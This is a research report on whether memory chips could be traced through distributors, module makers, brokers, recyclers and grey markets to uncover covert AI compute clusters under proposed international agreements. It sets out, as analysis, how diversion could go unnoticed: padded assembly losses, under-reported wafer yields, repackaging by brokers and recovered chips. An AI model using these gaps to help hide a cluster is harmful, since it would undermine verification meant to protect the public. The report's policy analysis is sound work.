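# Tracking DRAM to its end use through distributors, module makers and grey markets

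## What would it mean to track memory chips to a covert AI cluster?

Dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM, is the working memory of computers. DRAM chips hold the data a processor is using and lose it when the power goes off. They are used in phones, laptops, servers and graphics cards, as well as the machines that train and run AI models. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computing anyone may devote to AI. Under such an agreement, a government or a company might hide a covert cluster, a large group of AI processors that it ought to have declared. Tracking memory would mean following DRAM from the factories that make it to the machines that end up using it, in the hope of finding one.

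### What memory does, and the forms it comes in

An AI model is mostly a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a processor must fetch from memory before it can compute with them. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) compares an AI chip to a factory in which memory is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. If the belt is slow (low bandwidth), the processor sits idle. If the stockroom is small (low capacity), part of the model has to stay in slower storage, and copying data back and forth can cripple performance (Techzine, *Intel is launching an enterprise GPU with 480 GB of smartphone RAM*).

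People use "memory chip" loosely for several different objects that change hands, which makes tracking harder. Memory makers, mainly Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and China's CXMT, fabricate DRAM. They form circuits on a silicon wafer and cut the wafer into dies, each a single piece of circuitry. A packaged chip is one or more dies in a protective case with electrical contacts. A module is a small circuit board that carries several packaged chips and plugs into a computer. Module makers such as Kingston and ADATA buy chips and sell them in this form. Board makers assemble finished boards, such as graphics cards, which have memory soldered on next to a processor. When someone solders packaged chips to a board and sells the board under its own name and product number, a record that follows the chips ends there unless someone links them to the board.

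DRAM also comes in families, which differ in speed, power use and the way they connect to the processor.

| Family | Main uses | How it usually connects to the processor |
|---|---|---|
| DDR | Computers and servers | On plug-in modules |
| LPDDR (low-power DDR) | Phones and other low-power devices | Soldered to the board |
| GDDR (graphics DDR) | Graphics cards | Soldered to the board, around the processor |
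| HBM (high-bandwidth memory) | AI accelerators | In stacks, inside the processor's own package |

HBM is an unusual type of DRAM, made of several dies stacked on top of one another and joined by tiny vertical connections. The stack sits right beside the processor, where data can flow over many more parallel channels than a circuit board allows. Grunewald and Akula wrote in February 2026 that every major AI chip maker used HBM.

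Some newer accelerators (processors built for AI work) do without HBM. According to Mynavi News' *Intel、最大480GBメモリ搭載のAI推論向けGPU「D270」投入へ。350Wの空冷設計* (2026), Intel gave details on 12 October 2026 of the D270, a card that uses LPDDR5X, a recent generation of LPDDR, in place of HBM, and was already sending samples to customers. Intel used to call the card Crescent Island. Its own version has 160 GB of memory, but Mohan and Jiang (2026), in *Crescent Island*, explain that partner companies can build versions with up to 480 GB. So a board maker may decide how much memory goes on the card, and presumably buys it too. Leaked photographs of the circuit board, which appeared in Tom's Hardware's *Intel leans on LPDDR5X to dodge global HBM crisis*, show places for 20 packaged memory chips around a single processor, which works out at 8 GB per chip on Intel's card and 24 GB on the largest version. The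 drawback is slower memory. Mynavi News gives the bandwidth as 1.5 terabytes a second, while Tom's Hardware gives nearly 5 for Nvidia's older H200, which uses HBM.

TrendForce's *Qualcomm Targets NVIDIA, AMD with LPDDR-Based AI Chips* (2025) reported that Qualcomm had also turned from HBM to phone-type memory for its new accelerators. Qualcomm's *AI200* specifications list 768 GB of LPDDR per card and 56 cards per rack. They also list a bandwidth of 414 terabytes a second per rack, or about 7.4 per card, so ordinary memory need not be slow if a card reads from enough of it at once. On 17 November 2026, Qualcomm announced that selected customers could evaluate the AI200 through Cirrascale, a cloud company.

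Both products are at the sample and trial stage, and both companies sell them for inference (running finished models). It is unclear whether anyone would train a large model on them. Qualcomm may also use ordinary LPDDR only temporarily, since it plans to bond processor and memory into a single stack in its next two designs (Qualcomm, 2026). Still, the two products show that someone could assemble a large AI system without buying any HBM.

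### Why follow memory at all

Tracking memory chips is attractive to a verifier, meaning whoever checks that the parties keep an agreement, because AI processors are useless without memory and few companies make it. Wang's *Export Controls and HBM* compares the product plans of four major DRAM manufacturers, the same four named above. In principle, a verifier could start at those companies' factories and follow the chips from there.

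Tracking memory could also reveal processors that a verifier has missed. A state might design and fabricate AI processors at home, where no foreign registry would list them, and still need foreign DRAM. Huawei is roughly in this position. It designs its own AI processors, but Grunewald and Akula report that it relies mainly on HBM stockpiled from Samsung.

Other ways of finding a hidden cluster work less well as the cluster gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, but might fail below that. Smaller facilities look like ordinary buildings, and there are many more buildings of that size to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise concludes that tracking AI chips from manufacture onwards seems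 more effective than looking for undeclared data centres. Both findings support tracking AI processors, but extending them to memory requires further argument.

### Who has proposed tracking, and what they would track

The most detailed draft treaty is probably *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that regards smarter-than-human AI as a threat to human survival. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. The coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from production, and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) outside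 a monitored facility. A limit that low makes violations hard to detect by tracking memory, because a cluster can exceed it and still contain very little memory.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with seven other proposals. Seven of the eight include a registry of where AI chips are, and six include tracking of chip production. Only two include efforts to detect illegal trade in chips, the part closest to the problem of brokers and resellers. None of the survey's policy categories is specifically about memory, but the survey mentions memory when arguing that tracking would work. It says inspectors would have only a handful of sites to watch, because three firms make HBM, one makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates the packaging that frontier AI chips need. The analysis covers only AI accelerators, not consumer graphics processors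 or ordinary CPUs.

This reasoning holds well enough for HBM, but it doesn't automatically extend to all DRAM. According to Grunewald and Akula, three companies control 97% of HBM wafer production. An advanced packaging plant then has to join each HBM stack to its processor, and Wang puts TSMC's share of the main packaging technology at about 90%. LPDDR and GDDR skip that step because a board maker can solder them on. Tom's Hardware's *Intel details long-awaited Crescent Island AI GPU at Computex* (2026) cites as an advantage of the card that Intel can build it without scarce HBM or advanced packaging capacity. Without the packaging step, a verifier loses the best place to count memory chips.

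A purchase of ordinary DRAM is also weaker evidence of AI use than a purchase of HBM. A buyer of HBM almost certainly intends to build accelerators, but a buyer of LPDDR5X may well be making phones. Wang observes that Chinese makers such as CXMT have narrowed the gap with their competitors in traditional DRAM but remain years behind in HBM. A limit on ordinary DRAM therefore mostly can't rely on a shortage in China, as a limit on HBM can.

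All of this is planning for a treaty that nobody has signed. As of late November 2026, no international agreement limiting AI computing appears to be in force, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. The nearest thing to an agreement is talks between the United States and China. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would hold a dialogue by November. The experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected at most a mechanism for notifying each other of dangerous incidents, with no negotiation over comprehensive governance. In November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the American treasury secretary said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions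 that use AI. No written statement from their talks includes this agreement, and Trump has declared that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

### Checks, records and the grey market

A verifier who wanted to follow memory would have two main tools, end-use checks and chain-of-custody records. An end-use check is an inquiry or inspection into who uses a product and for what. Before shipment, an official can ask whether the buyer is a real company with a plausible need. After shipment, an inspector can visit to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be. A chain-of-custody record lists every holder of an item or batch, from the maker to the current owner. It is supposed to cover the product's whole life rather than one point in it, so it depends on every holder to record the next one truthfully.

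Both are meant to catch diversion, the movement of goods from their declared use or buyer to an undeclared one. Suppose a trading company buys LPDDR5X chips, declares them for a phone factory, and then sells them to a firm that assembles AI cards for a covert cluster. The chips are genuine and everyone has been paid, but the declaration is now false.

Diversion is easy to confuse with the grey market, which is trade in genuine goods outside the channels that the maker authorised. For example, a computer manufacturer that bought too many modules might sell the surplus to a broker, a reseller with no contract with the memory maker. Such grey-market sales are often legal. Counterfeit goods are not what their labels claim, such as old or low-grade chips with new markings. Stolen goods may be genuine but were taken without the owner's consent. Smuggled goods have crossed a border illegally. These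 categories can overlap, as when a broker buys genuine chips legally on the grey market and then smuggles them.

A test for counterfeits won't detect a diverted chip, because the chip is genuine. The victim of a theft has a reason to call the police, but neither party to a willing grey-market sale has much reason to report it unless the law requires it.

### Two kinds of control, and two jobs for tracking

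Most experience with tracking chips across borders comes from export control, where one state polices what leaves its territory or, in some cases, what foreign companies make with its technology. The United States, for example, has restricted HBM sales to China since December 2024. China never agreed to these restrictions and has no duty to help enforce them. The enforcing state has the most power over the seller, which it can license, fine or prosecute.

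Under a mutual agreement, the suspected state must admit inspectors, which gives a verifier a right to access that an export-control officer can only request. But the suspected state may also be the evader. In an export-control case, the usual suspect is a company, and an honest local government could help by opening customs files or confirming that a buyer exists. If the government is running the covert cluster, it may have forged those files. It may not even need to import chips. China could supply a hidden cluster with chips from CXMT, and the United States could use chips that Micron makes domestically, so there would be no border crossing to detect. Scher and colleagues assume this low level of trust, and their draft allows each country to verify the other's compliance by its own means.

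Under either kind of control, tracking has to reveal when memory has left its declared path and connect that memory to a cluster. Detecting a departure requires a declared path, counts accurate enough to show that something is missing, and a way to tell suspicious departures from innocent ones, since companies resell surplus stock all the time. Connecting the memory to a cluster means tracing a missing batch to particular machines in a particular building, possibly after the chips have passed through several owners and onto boards with another company's name on them.

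Figures on AI accelerators show that finding out who owns a chip can be much easier than finding the facility that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research organisation Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78%, to the company that owns them. The facilities that Epoch AI identified house only 15%. The gap is partly due to Epoch AI looking only for large sites and using public sources, and inspectors with legal powers would do better. But accelerators should be easier to track than memory, because they are expensive, come from a small number of sellers, and in many cases belong to well-known companies that were not trying to hide. A packaged LPDDR chip costs far less, and the same part can go into a phone.

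## Who handles a memory chip between the factory and the finished machine?

A memory chip can reach a finished machine after one sale or after half a dozen. On the shortest route, a memory maker sells to a large company that builds the chips into its own products. On longer routes, the chips first pass through distributors, module makers and brokers. Each company normally has records of whom it bought from and whom it sold to, but knows little about anyone further along the chain in either direction. To trace the whole path, a verifier has to combine records from several companies, and may fail if one company's records are missing or false.

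A buyer sends a purchase order, the seller issues an invoice and a packing list, a carrier issues a transport document, and someone files a customs declaration if the goods cross a border. Buyer and seller each keep copies, chiefly for their accountants and the tax authorities. These papers give a part number, a quantity and a price. Memory makers also label each reel or tray of chips with a lot number, which identifies the production batch. An invoice needn't repeat that number, so the label may be the only link between the chips and their batch. If someone repacks the chips and throws the label away, an invoice for 2,000 chips will match any 2,000 chips of the same type.

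### Direct contracts and contract manufacturers

In the simplest route, a memory maker sells under contract to a company that uses memory in bulk, such as a phone brand or a cloud company. Three memory makers, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, took about 90% of the world's $53.6 billion in DRAM revenue in the last quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq (2026).

There are also few large buyers. Micron's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to American regulators, describes a business unit that serves the largest cloud companies and also sells HBM to data-centre customers of every size. The unit brought in $13.5 billion in the fiscal year to August 2025, when Micron's DRAM revenue was $28.6 billion. If the unit sold little besides DRAM, it accounted for nearly half of that DRAM revenue. According to a company profile on Medici List, a weaker source, Micron's ten largest customers have historically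 accounted for about half of its revenue.

The contract sets where ownership passes, which may be the factory gate, a port or the customer's warehouse. Some suppliers keep stock near a customer's plant and own it until the customer takes it, so chips can sit in another country for weeks and still appear in the memory maker's inventory. After the sale, the memory maker has the buyer's name, the quantity and the delivery address. It usually also has a good idea of which product the chips will go into, because large customers test a memory part in their own designs before ordering it in volume. It doesn't automatically learn which data centre a server ended up in, or whether the customer resold surplus chips.

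Many brands have no factories of their own and hire contract manufacturers, which assemble products to another company's design. Sometimes the brand buys the memory and sends it to the manufacturer, which then holds chips it doesn't own. In other cases the manufacturer buys the memory itself, so the memory maker invoices a company that may be assembling phones, routers and servers for a dozen brands at once. The memory maker may then not know which brand's product its chips went into. In both cases, the manufacturer has the best records of which chips went into which production run.

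A manufacturer also orders more chips than the design needs, because assembly damages some of them. Suppose it needs a million chips and adds 2% for losses. The extra 20,000 would fill 1,000 cards like Intel's D270, at 20 chips each. If the manufacturer damaged fewer chips than it claimed and sold the spare ones, the sold chips would look like ordinary assembly losses in its records.

### Authorised distributors

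Companies too small to interest a memory maker usually buy from an authorised distributor, which takes ownership of a large shipment, stores it and resells it in smaller lots. Micron's annual report for fiscal 2013, *10-K 2013 Q4* (2013), lists distributors as a sales channel alongside the company's own sales force and independent sales representatives. The representatives matter less for tracking because they generally bring in orders for a commission and never own the goods.

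The distributor keeps the invoices to its own customers. Its contract often requires it to report those customers to the memory maker, which may use the reports to settle discounts. So a memory maker may see one sale beyond its own, but not what the customer does next. If the customer is a trading company, the firm in the distributor's report will never use the chips. Even when the memory maker asks who the end customer is, it gets whatever name the reseller supplies.

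How much DRAM takes this route is uncertain. Micron describes its sales channels but doesn't give the share sold through distributors. If ten customers really bring in half of Micron's revenue, the other half comes from all the smaller buyers, direct or not. This doesn't cap distributors' share at half, because a large distributor could be one of the ten.

### Module makers

The figures for module makers are better. The market research firm TrendForce estimates their revenue every year. Its *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025) put 2024 revenue at $13.3 billion. 聯合新聞網's *缺貨推升售價…去年模組廠營收年增率勁升59% 歷年之最* reports that TrendForce's total for 2025 is $21.2 billion, a 59% increase and the largest annual rise on record.

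| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of module makers | $13.3 billion | $21.2 billion |
| Kingston's share | 66% | 62% |
| Share of the top five | 81% | 77% |
| Share of companies outside the published ranking | 17% (about $2.3 billion) | 19% (about $4.0 billion) |

The published ranking named eight companies for 2024 and nine for 2025. It covers third-party module makers, so it leaves out modules that Samsung or Micron sell themselves. According to the notes to the 2025 table, reproduced in 辛 (2026), *连续23年领跑 金士顿稳居2025年内存模组供应商排行榜榜首*, TrendForce estimated each company's DRAM revenue and counted white-label modules, which a module maker produces for sale under another company's brand. The company named on a module is therefore not necessarily the one that bought the chips.

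Module makers handle only a small share of all DRAM. By Evertiq's figures, memory makers took in about $95 billion in the second half of 2025 alone, and module makers' revenue for the entire year was 22% of that. Module makers' share of the year's chips must be well below 22%, because memory makers also had revenue in the first half and module prices include the module makers' own costs and profit.

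When a module maker buys chips, it takes ownership and keeps the supplier's invoice. The memory maker knows how many chips it sold to Kingston, say, but not which modules they went into or who bought those modules. Only the module maker's production records connect the chips to the modules, and only if the company logs which lot of chips went into which production run.

Kingston's size is convenient for a verifier, because its books alone would cover about three-fifths of the trade by revenue. Kingston (2025) noted that its nearest rival had only 5% in 2024. But a covert buyer would probably prefer the smaller firms. Those outside the ranking had combined sales of about $4 billion in 2025, and checking all their books would take many auditors. Even some ranked firms have widely scattered customers. AGI, in ninth place, sells to consumers in Japan, Europe and the United States, mainly through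 online shops.

Part of the trade also bypasses the three big memory makers. Ramaxel, third in 2025, grew by 153%, the fastest of the nine. 聯合新聞網 links this growth to Ramaxel's work with Chinese chip suppliers and cloud companies on server modules. A verifier would not find these modules' chips even in a complete set of invoices from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron.

Module makers stockpile chips, so a verifier comparing a year's purchases with a year's sales would find large gaps even at companies that had done nothing wrong. Kingston built up ample stock during 2024 and 2025 and sold heavily once prices rose in the second half of 2025. ADATA, in second place, also profited from chips it had bought cheaply earlier in the price cycle. From the second quarter of 2025, some module makers also hoarded DDR4, an older generation of DDR, because of tariffs and because memory makers planned to stop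 producing it.

### Mixed suppliers and lower grades

Module makers can switch suppliers easily because industry standards fix how each type of chip connects and behaves. A module might contain Samsung chips in spring and SK hynix chips in autumn under the same product number. The difference rarely matters to a shop or a computer owner, but it means a verifier can't tell who made the chips from the product number on an invoice.

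Chips also come in grades. A memory maker tests each die on the wafer and again after packaging. Parts that pass every test get the maker's own name and a full speed rating. Makers of cheap modules and simple electronics buy parts that run only at lower speeds or have faulty areas that someone must switch off. Micron, for example, has long sold lower-grade parts under a separate name, SpecTek. Traders also sell "eTT" (for "effectively tested") chips, which have passed only basic tests, and "UTT" chips, which are untested. The module maker does the remaining testing and may print its own logo on the chips that pass. A chip with a module maker's logo no longer shows on its package who fabricated it, even if nobody has cheated.

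Micron also sells DRAM as wafers, according to its annual report. The buyer of a wafer has to cut, package and test the dies or pay someone else to do it, so the memory maker can't know exactly how many usable chips the wafer yields. Suppose a wafer holds 1,000 dies and 920 work. A dishonest buyer could report 850 and sell the other 70 without any record, and an auditor would have to know that factory's usual failure rate very well to notice.

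It is unclear what share of the market lower-grade and untested chips make up, and module makers have little reason to advertise them. TrendForce reports that in late 2024, when module makers struggled to pass higher chip costs on to their sales channels, some turned to cheaper chips recovered from servers. Slow or faulty chips would make a poor AI accelerator, but a buyer with good engineers could test a mixed batch and keep the best.

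### How board makers get graphics memory

Nvidia designs graphics processors, and board makers such as Asus and MSI build many of the cards that use them. Nvidia has usually sold these companies each processor and its matching GDDR as a kit. When it does, the memory maker invoices Nvidia, which owns the GDDR until it sells the kit. This helps a verifier because Nvidia's records link a quantity of memory to a number of processors. A board maker that received 10,000 kits should have built about 10,000 cards and have very little GDDR left over.

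Nvidia may no longer work this way. In late 2025 the hardware press reported, without confirmation, that it had begun to ship processors alone, leaving board makers to find their own GDDR. If so, a board maker can order more memory than its processors need, and the excess will appear only in its own records. Large board makers could probably sign contracts with memory makers, but smaller ones might have to buy from distributors and brokers, so the memory would have more owners between the factory and the card. Intel's partners may face the same choice when buying LPDDR5X if they build larger versions of the D270.

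Counting all the GDDR or LPDDR that a memory maker sells would be laborious, because a verifier would have to include many kinds of product, each under its own part number. Micron, for example, sells GDDR for game consoles, data centres and graphics cards. It also sells packages that combine LPDDR with storage memory, and in 2025 it began mass production of a small LPDDR5 module for servers.

### Brokers and the spot market

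Brokers buy wherever they can find stock, perhaps from a manufacturer with a surplus, a module maker, a distributor or another broker. Most own the chips briefly, but some only introduce a buyer to a seller, and the goods go straight from one to the other. The buyer gets an invoice from the broker, who keeps the earlier invoice private because a customer who knew the source could buy there directly next time. A verifier can therefore infer very little from a broker's refusal to name its supplier. By this stage the memory maker usually does not know who has the chips.

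Brokers do much of their business on the spot market, where buyers pay the day's price, but authorised distributors and module makers can sell there too. The spot market is probably small. TrendForce's news item *China’s DDR5 Price Drop Driven by Secondary-Market Modules* (April 2026) repeats an estimate from an outside writer, Richard's Research Blog, that spot sales of chips and modules make up only about 1–5% of the DRAM market. The news item doesn't explain how the blog arrived at the figure, or whether it measures sales by value or by quantity of memory, which could differ a lot when spot prices are far above contract prices. It is also unclear whether a chip that three brokers sell in turn counts once or three times.

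If the estimate refers to money, the spot market was worth between $0.5 billion and $2.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. That is small for the memory industry but a lot for a verifier to track, since even the lower figure is about a thousand times the $500,000 of AI hardware that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep unmonitored.

Prices on this market are hard to interpret. In spring 2026, reported spot prices in Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, fell by around 30%, and people in the industry debated whether demand was collapsing. According to TrendForce's sources, the quotes mostly reflected memory from retired servers, while modules with original chips kept their price. If industry observers can confuse these two sets of prices, an outside inspector will probably struggle to spot unusual buying from prices alone.

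### What the 2026 shortage changed

AI companies bought so much memory in 2026 that everyone else ran short. Some prices rose tenfold within a year, according to *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* (Wall Street Journal, via Hindustan Times, November 2026). Customers and memory makers had often relied on informal understandings for long-term supply. Both sides now want binding contracts of up to five years, with the customer paying some 25–30% in advance. Micron (2026) announced "Strategic Customer Agreements" with its June results, and by November it had sold at least $150 billion of supply under multi-year contracts. SK hynix has sold all its DRAM through 2029. Memory makers can largely dictate terms. Micron's operating profit was 80% of revenue in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, up from 23% a year earlier. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) describes the period as one of exceptional pricing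 strength.

Buyers without such contracts have had to search for chips. One client of the consulting firm Seraph, a developer of driver-assistance systems, turned to hundreds of brokers and the grey market and paid up to 40 times its budgeted price for one component. Purism, a small American maker of computers and phones, also contacts hundreds of brokers, checks eBay daily and will buy even five or twelve units at a time.

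Module makers are short of chips too. In *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*, Uko (2026) reported in July that the chief executive of Apacer, a module maker, expected a fall of that size in 2027 because HBM and server memory were taking up manufacturing capacity. Apacer sells memory and benefits when customers fear a shortage and order early, so the figure is best read as a warning. But the company has acted as if it believes the figure, stockpiling $383 million of memory and raising another $124 million to secure more.

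That stockpile is very large for Apacer. The company ranked eighth in TrendForce's 2025 list, where the sixth to ninth companies together had only about 4% of module revenue, so its DRAM revenue for the year can hardly have exceeded about $350 million. Some of the stock is probably flash storage, which Apacer also sells, and prices have risen since then. Even so, a company can evidently hold roughly a year's sales of memory for purely commercial reasons. If chips went missing from such a stockpile, outsiders probably would not notice for months.

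Scarcity makes the trade easier to see in some ways. Long contracts commit more of the supply to named buyers on agreed schedules, and advance payments leave bank records. A newcomer who wants a large quantity also stands out. An investor recalled Elon Musk saying that he had offered Samsung a long-term commitment and then financing guarantees for new factories, but was told that everyone else was offering the same. Having to buy in small lots is also a serious obstacle. Filling 1,000 cards with 20 chips each would take about 1,700 purchases of twelve chips, and any of the sellers might disclose the sale.

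Scarcity makes the trade harder to see in some ways. Honest companies now behave as a covert buyer would, approaching hundreds of strangers and paying whatever they ask. They also have less time for checks. One Seraph client found South Korean modules with a broker in China but took five days to approve the payment. By then the offer had expired and the price had risen by half, so the company walked away. Memory also turns up in unexpected places for innocent reasons, and deliveries change destination at the last moment. W5 Technologies, an American maker of defence communications equipment, was told that its servers were on their way, then days later that the supplier had reassigned them to a "more important order". Scarcity has also made it more tempting to mix batches. The head of the Finnish phone maker Jolla said that some brokers slip used parts, worth about half as much, into batches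 they sell as new. Jolla now tests random samples.

Scarcity probably makes large first sales easier to detect and small resales harder. This helps operators of covert clusters that need only a little memory. Operators of large ones would do better to find a company with a supply contract that is willing to order chips for them, because the extra order would look like stockpiling at a time when other buyers are stockpiling too.

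### One batch, four owners

In a hypothetical example, a memory maker sells 10,000 LPDDR5X chips from a single production lot to an authorised distributor, which sells them to a phone manufacturer. The manufacturer uses 6,000 chips, then cuts production because higher memory prices have hurt sales, and sells the other 4,000 to a broker. The broker also has 6,000 chips of the same type from three other sellers. It moves all 10,000 of its chips from their original packaging into fresh trays, then sells half to a board maker and half to other customers. The board maker solders its 5,000 chips onto 250 AI cards.

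| Owner | Chips received | Chips passed on | What the owner's papers can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributor | 10,000 from the memory maker | 10,000 to the phone manufacturer | The lot number and the customer's name |
| Phone manufacturer | 10,000 from the distributor | 6,000 in phones, 4,000 to the broker | Where the surplus went and, if the labels survive, its lot number |
| Broker | 4,000 from the phone manufacturer, 6,000 from others | 5,000 to the board maker, 5,000 to others | Names and totals, but not whose chips went to whom |
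| Board maker | 5,000 from the broker | 5,000 on 250 cards | The broker's name and the number of cards |

The memory maker is the first to lose track of the batch. If the distributor reports its sales, the memory maker knows that a phone manufacturer bought 10,000 chips for phones. That was true at the time, but the memory maker has no reason to hear about the 4,000 chips that later left the manufacturer.

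The origin of the chips is lost when the broker empties the trays. Suppose a verifier gets every invoice from all four owners, and all of them are honest. The invoices show that 4,000 of the broker's 10,000 chips came from the phone manufacturer and that 5,000 went to the board maker. Those 5,000 might include all 4,000 of the phone manufacturer's chips or none of them, because the other sellers' 6,000 were enough to fill the order. If the broker mixed the chips thoroughly, about 2,000 of the phone manufacturer's chips are on the AI cards, roughly eight per card, but no document can show which chips they are or which cards they are on.

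## How do chips from scrapped equipment return to the market?

The phone manufacturer in the last example put 6,000 chips into phones, as it had declared, and a verifier would probably stop tracking them at that point. But when people scrap phones and servers for being slow, broken or costly to run, the memory often still works. Recyclers resell it as whole modules or loose chips, and a covert buyer can get it from them without buying from a memory maker.

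### From a retired server to a new module

Servers are a good source of used memory because each holds several modules and cloud companies retire many servers at once. Sims (2026), an Australian recycling company, described the process to investors in March. Its staff collect racks from the data centres of hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds, and take them to a Sims site, where they remove, inspect and test the memory modules and other parts. The hyperscaler takes back whatever it wants for new servers or spares. Sims sells the rest and recycles the metal. The two companies share the resale revenue, so the hyperscaler has a reason to ask how many modules Sims sold.

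Smaller companies have less reason to count parts. Once a company has written off a server, its parts have no value in the accounts. Jacobs, in *72 sticks of server RAM were headed for the trash*, retells a Reddit story about a company that set aside 72 working modules for disposal after an upgrade in 2024. An employee took them home, apparently without anyone at the company missing them, and later gave them to a relative. Similar modules sold for about $35 each at the time and have since risen to about $288, so the 72 are now worth more than $20,000 at retail prices.

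A used module normally still has its maker's label, so someone could match it to an old invoice. But as Jacobs notes, ordinary desktop computers don't accept this type of server module, which limits the number of buyers. The chips on it have more uses. A recovery company can take them off the board, leaving the label behind, then replace the tiny balls of solder that connect a chip to its board (known as reballing), and test and sort the chips. A module maker mounts the good ones on new circuit boards.

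In *Why Memory Price Drops Don’t Mean Stability* (2026), Reconext says that it buys whole devices for the chips in them, and that customers usually couldn't tell a recovered chip from a new one. It says its site in Penang, Malaysia, is expanding from 100,000 chips a month towards 800,000, and that it set up the initial capacity in less than six weeks. Reconext is advertising its services, and some of the chips may be flash storage, which it also recovers, rather than DRAM. If the six-week figure is roughly right, a verifier's list of recovery sites could be out of date within two months.

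### Market reports from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, TrendForce's *NAND Flash Prices Up or Stable; DRAM Prices Continuing to Decline* (2023) described an influx of chips stripped from retired server modules. Most came from the older production lines of the two large South Korean memory makers, and they ended up in PCs and consumer electronics. The influx pushed down the spot price of DDR4, which was about $1.49 for a common 1 GB chip. Two weeks later, TrendForce's *Memory Spot Prices Update* (2023) reported that the influx was still lowering DDR4 prices but was not affecting DDR5.

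Stripping chips usually isn't worth the labour cost, because used chips aren't much cheaper than new ones. Tom's Hardware explained at the time that DDR4 was an exception because many companies were moving to servers that took only DDR5, which left them with large amounts of DDR4. The site inferred from the volume that someone had automated the work, and guessed that the business would be temporary.

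Chips from scrapped equipment were still returning to the market in late 2024, when some module makers turned to chips recovered from servers, according to TrendForce. A new module from an ordinary company may therefore contain chips that have already spent years in a server. TrendForce didn't name the module makers or give quantities.

In April 2026, TrendForce's sources on the fall in Shenzhen prices were talking about used DDR5, including modules with de-soldered chips. If they are right, recovered chips took less than three years to reach the generation that new servers use. But Reconext wrote in the same month that DDR5 was "not really entering the secondary market yet", and TrendForce's article also mentions traders selling stock to lock in profits. The safest reading is that some recovered DDR5 is on sale in Shenzhen and nobody has published a reliable quantity.

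The shortage has made recovery much more profitable. Sims told investors that used DDR4 had sold for about half the spot price of new chips, and for 25–30% of that price when it was rising fast. A used 16 GB DDR4 module in Shenzhen cost around 450 yuan in July 2026, according to TrendForce's *China Memory Prices Show Early Signs of Easing* (2026). That was more than 30% below the peak at the start of the year but five to six times the price a year earlier.

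### Recovered chips in phones, and used chips sold as new

Phone makers have begun to use recovered chips too. Business Standard's *New phones, old chips* reports TrendForce's estimate that reballed memory will be in 3–4% of smartphones in 2026 and 7–9% in 2027. Most of it is 4 GB LPDDR4X chips, an older generation of LPDDR, in phones that cost less than $200. If companies ship roughly a billion phones in 2026, the estimate for that year implies 30–40 million recovered chips, or about 120–160 million GB.

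The evidence for this is weaker than the precise percentages make it seem. Suppliers told the research firm Techarc that budget brands were using reballed memory, but Techarc couldn't verify it. IDC, another research firm, has no figures of its own but considers TrendForce's plausible. In September, TechRadar's *AI’s memory crunch is giving battered smartphones a second life* reported that manufacturers were not yet routinely taking memory out of damaged phones to put in new ones. That report and TrendForce's figures could both be true, since independent recyclers may be removing the memory and a few per cent of phones would not make the practice routine.

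Buyers often don't know they are getting used chips. Some phone brands buy them through grey-market recyclers without telling customers, according to a Korea Herald report relayed in The Tribune's *Budget smartphone makers turn to recycled memory as costs surge*. Phone makers may be deceived too. Jolla runs electrical stress tests on random samples to catch brokers who pass off used parts as new, according to Hindustan Times.

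Random sampling works well against this kind of fraud if the test can recognise a used chip. When a tenth of a large batch is used, testing 30 chips will catch at least one about 96% of the time. But a stress test is better at finding weak chips than old ones, so a used chip in good condition may pass. Verifiers also can't rely on complaints from a covert buyer who, unlike Jolla, may be happy with used chips. The fraud makes tracking less reliable too, because when brokers sell old chips as new, the invoices for new chips can add up to more than the factories made.

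### Graphics cards rebuilt for AI

So far the recovered chips have gone mostly into ordinary computers and cheap phones. Graphics cards are the best-documented case of used memory moving from consumer products into AI work. Workshops in China take apart Nvidia gaming cards and rebuild them with twice the memory. The extra memory doesn't make the processor faster, but it lets the card hold a larger AI model, which is mainly useful for inference.

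Cards of this kind have circulated in China since at least late June 2024, according to TechSpot. The article covered the RTX 4090D, a version of Nvidia's RTX 4090 for the Chinese market. The standard card has 24 GB of memory in twelve GDDR6X chips, and the rebuilt version has 48 GB. Since 4 GB GDDR6X chips did not exist, the workshops had probably designed a new board with room for 24 chips.

How many such cards exist is unknown, though there is some evidence of a regular business.

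- Wccftech writes of whole factories in China that dismantle gaming cards and put the parts on new boards for large-scale AI use.
- Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* found 48 GB cards on sale in 2025 for roughly $2,700 to $5,500.
- Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* found the Chinese cloud company AutoDL renting out rebuilt 48 GB and 32 GB cards.
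- TweakTown describes rebuilt RTX 4080 cards as a proper segment of the second-hand market.

AutoDL's offer is perhaps the best evidence, because a cloud company needs a steady supply of cards that work well enough for paying customers. None of these articles gives a count of the cards, and several rely on online listings or photographs.

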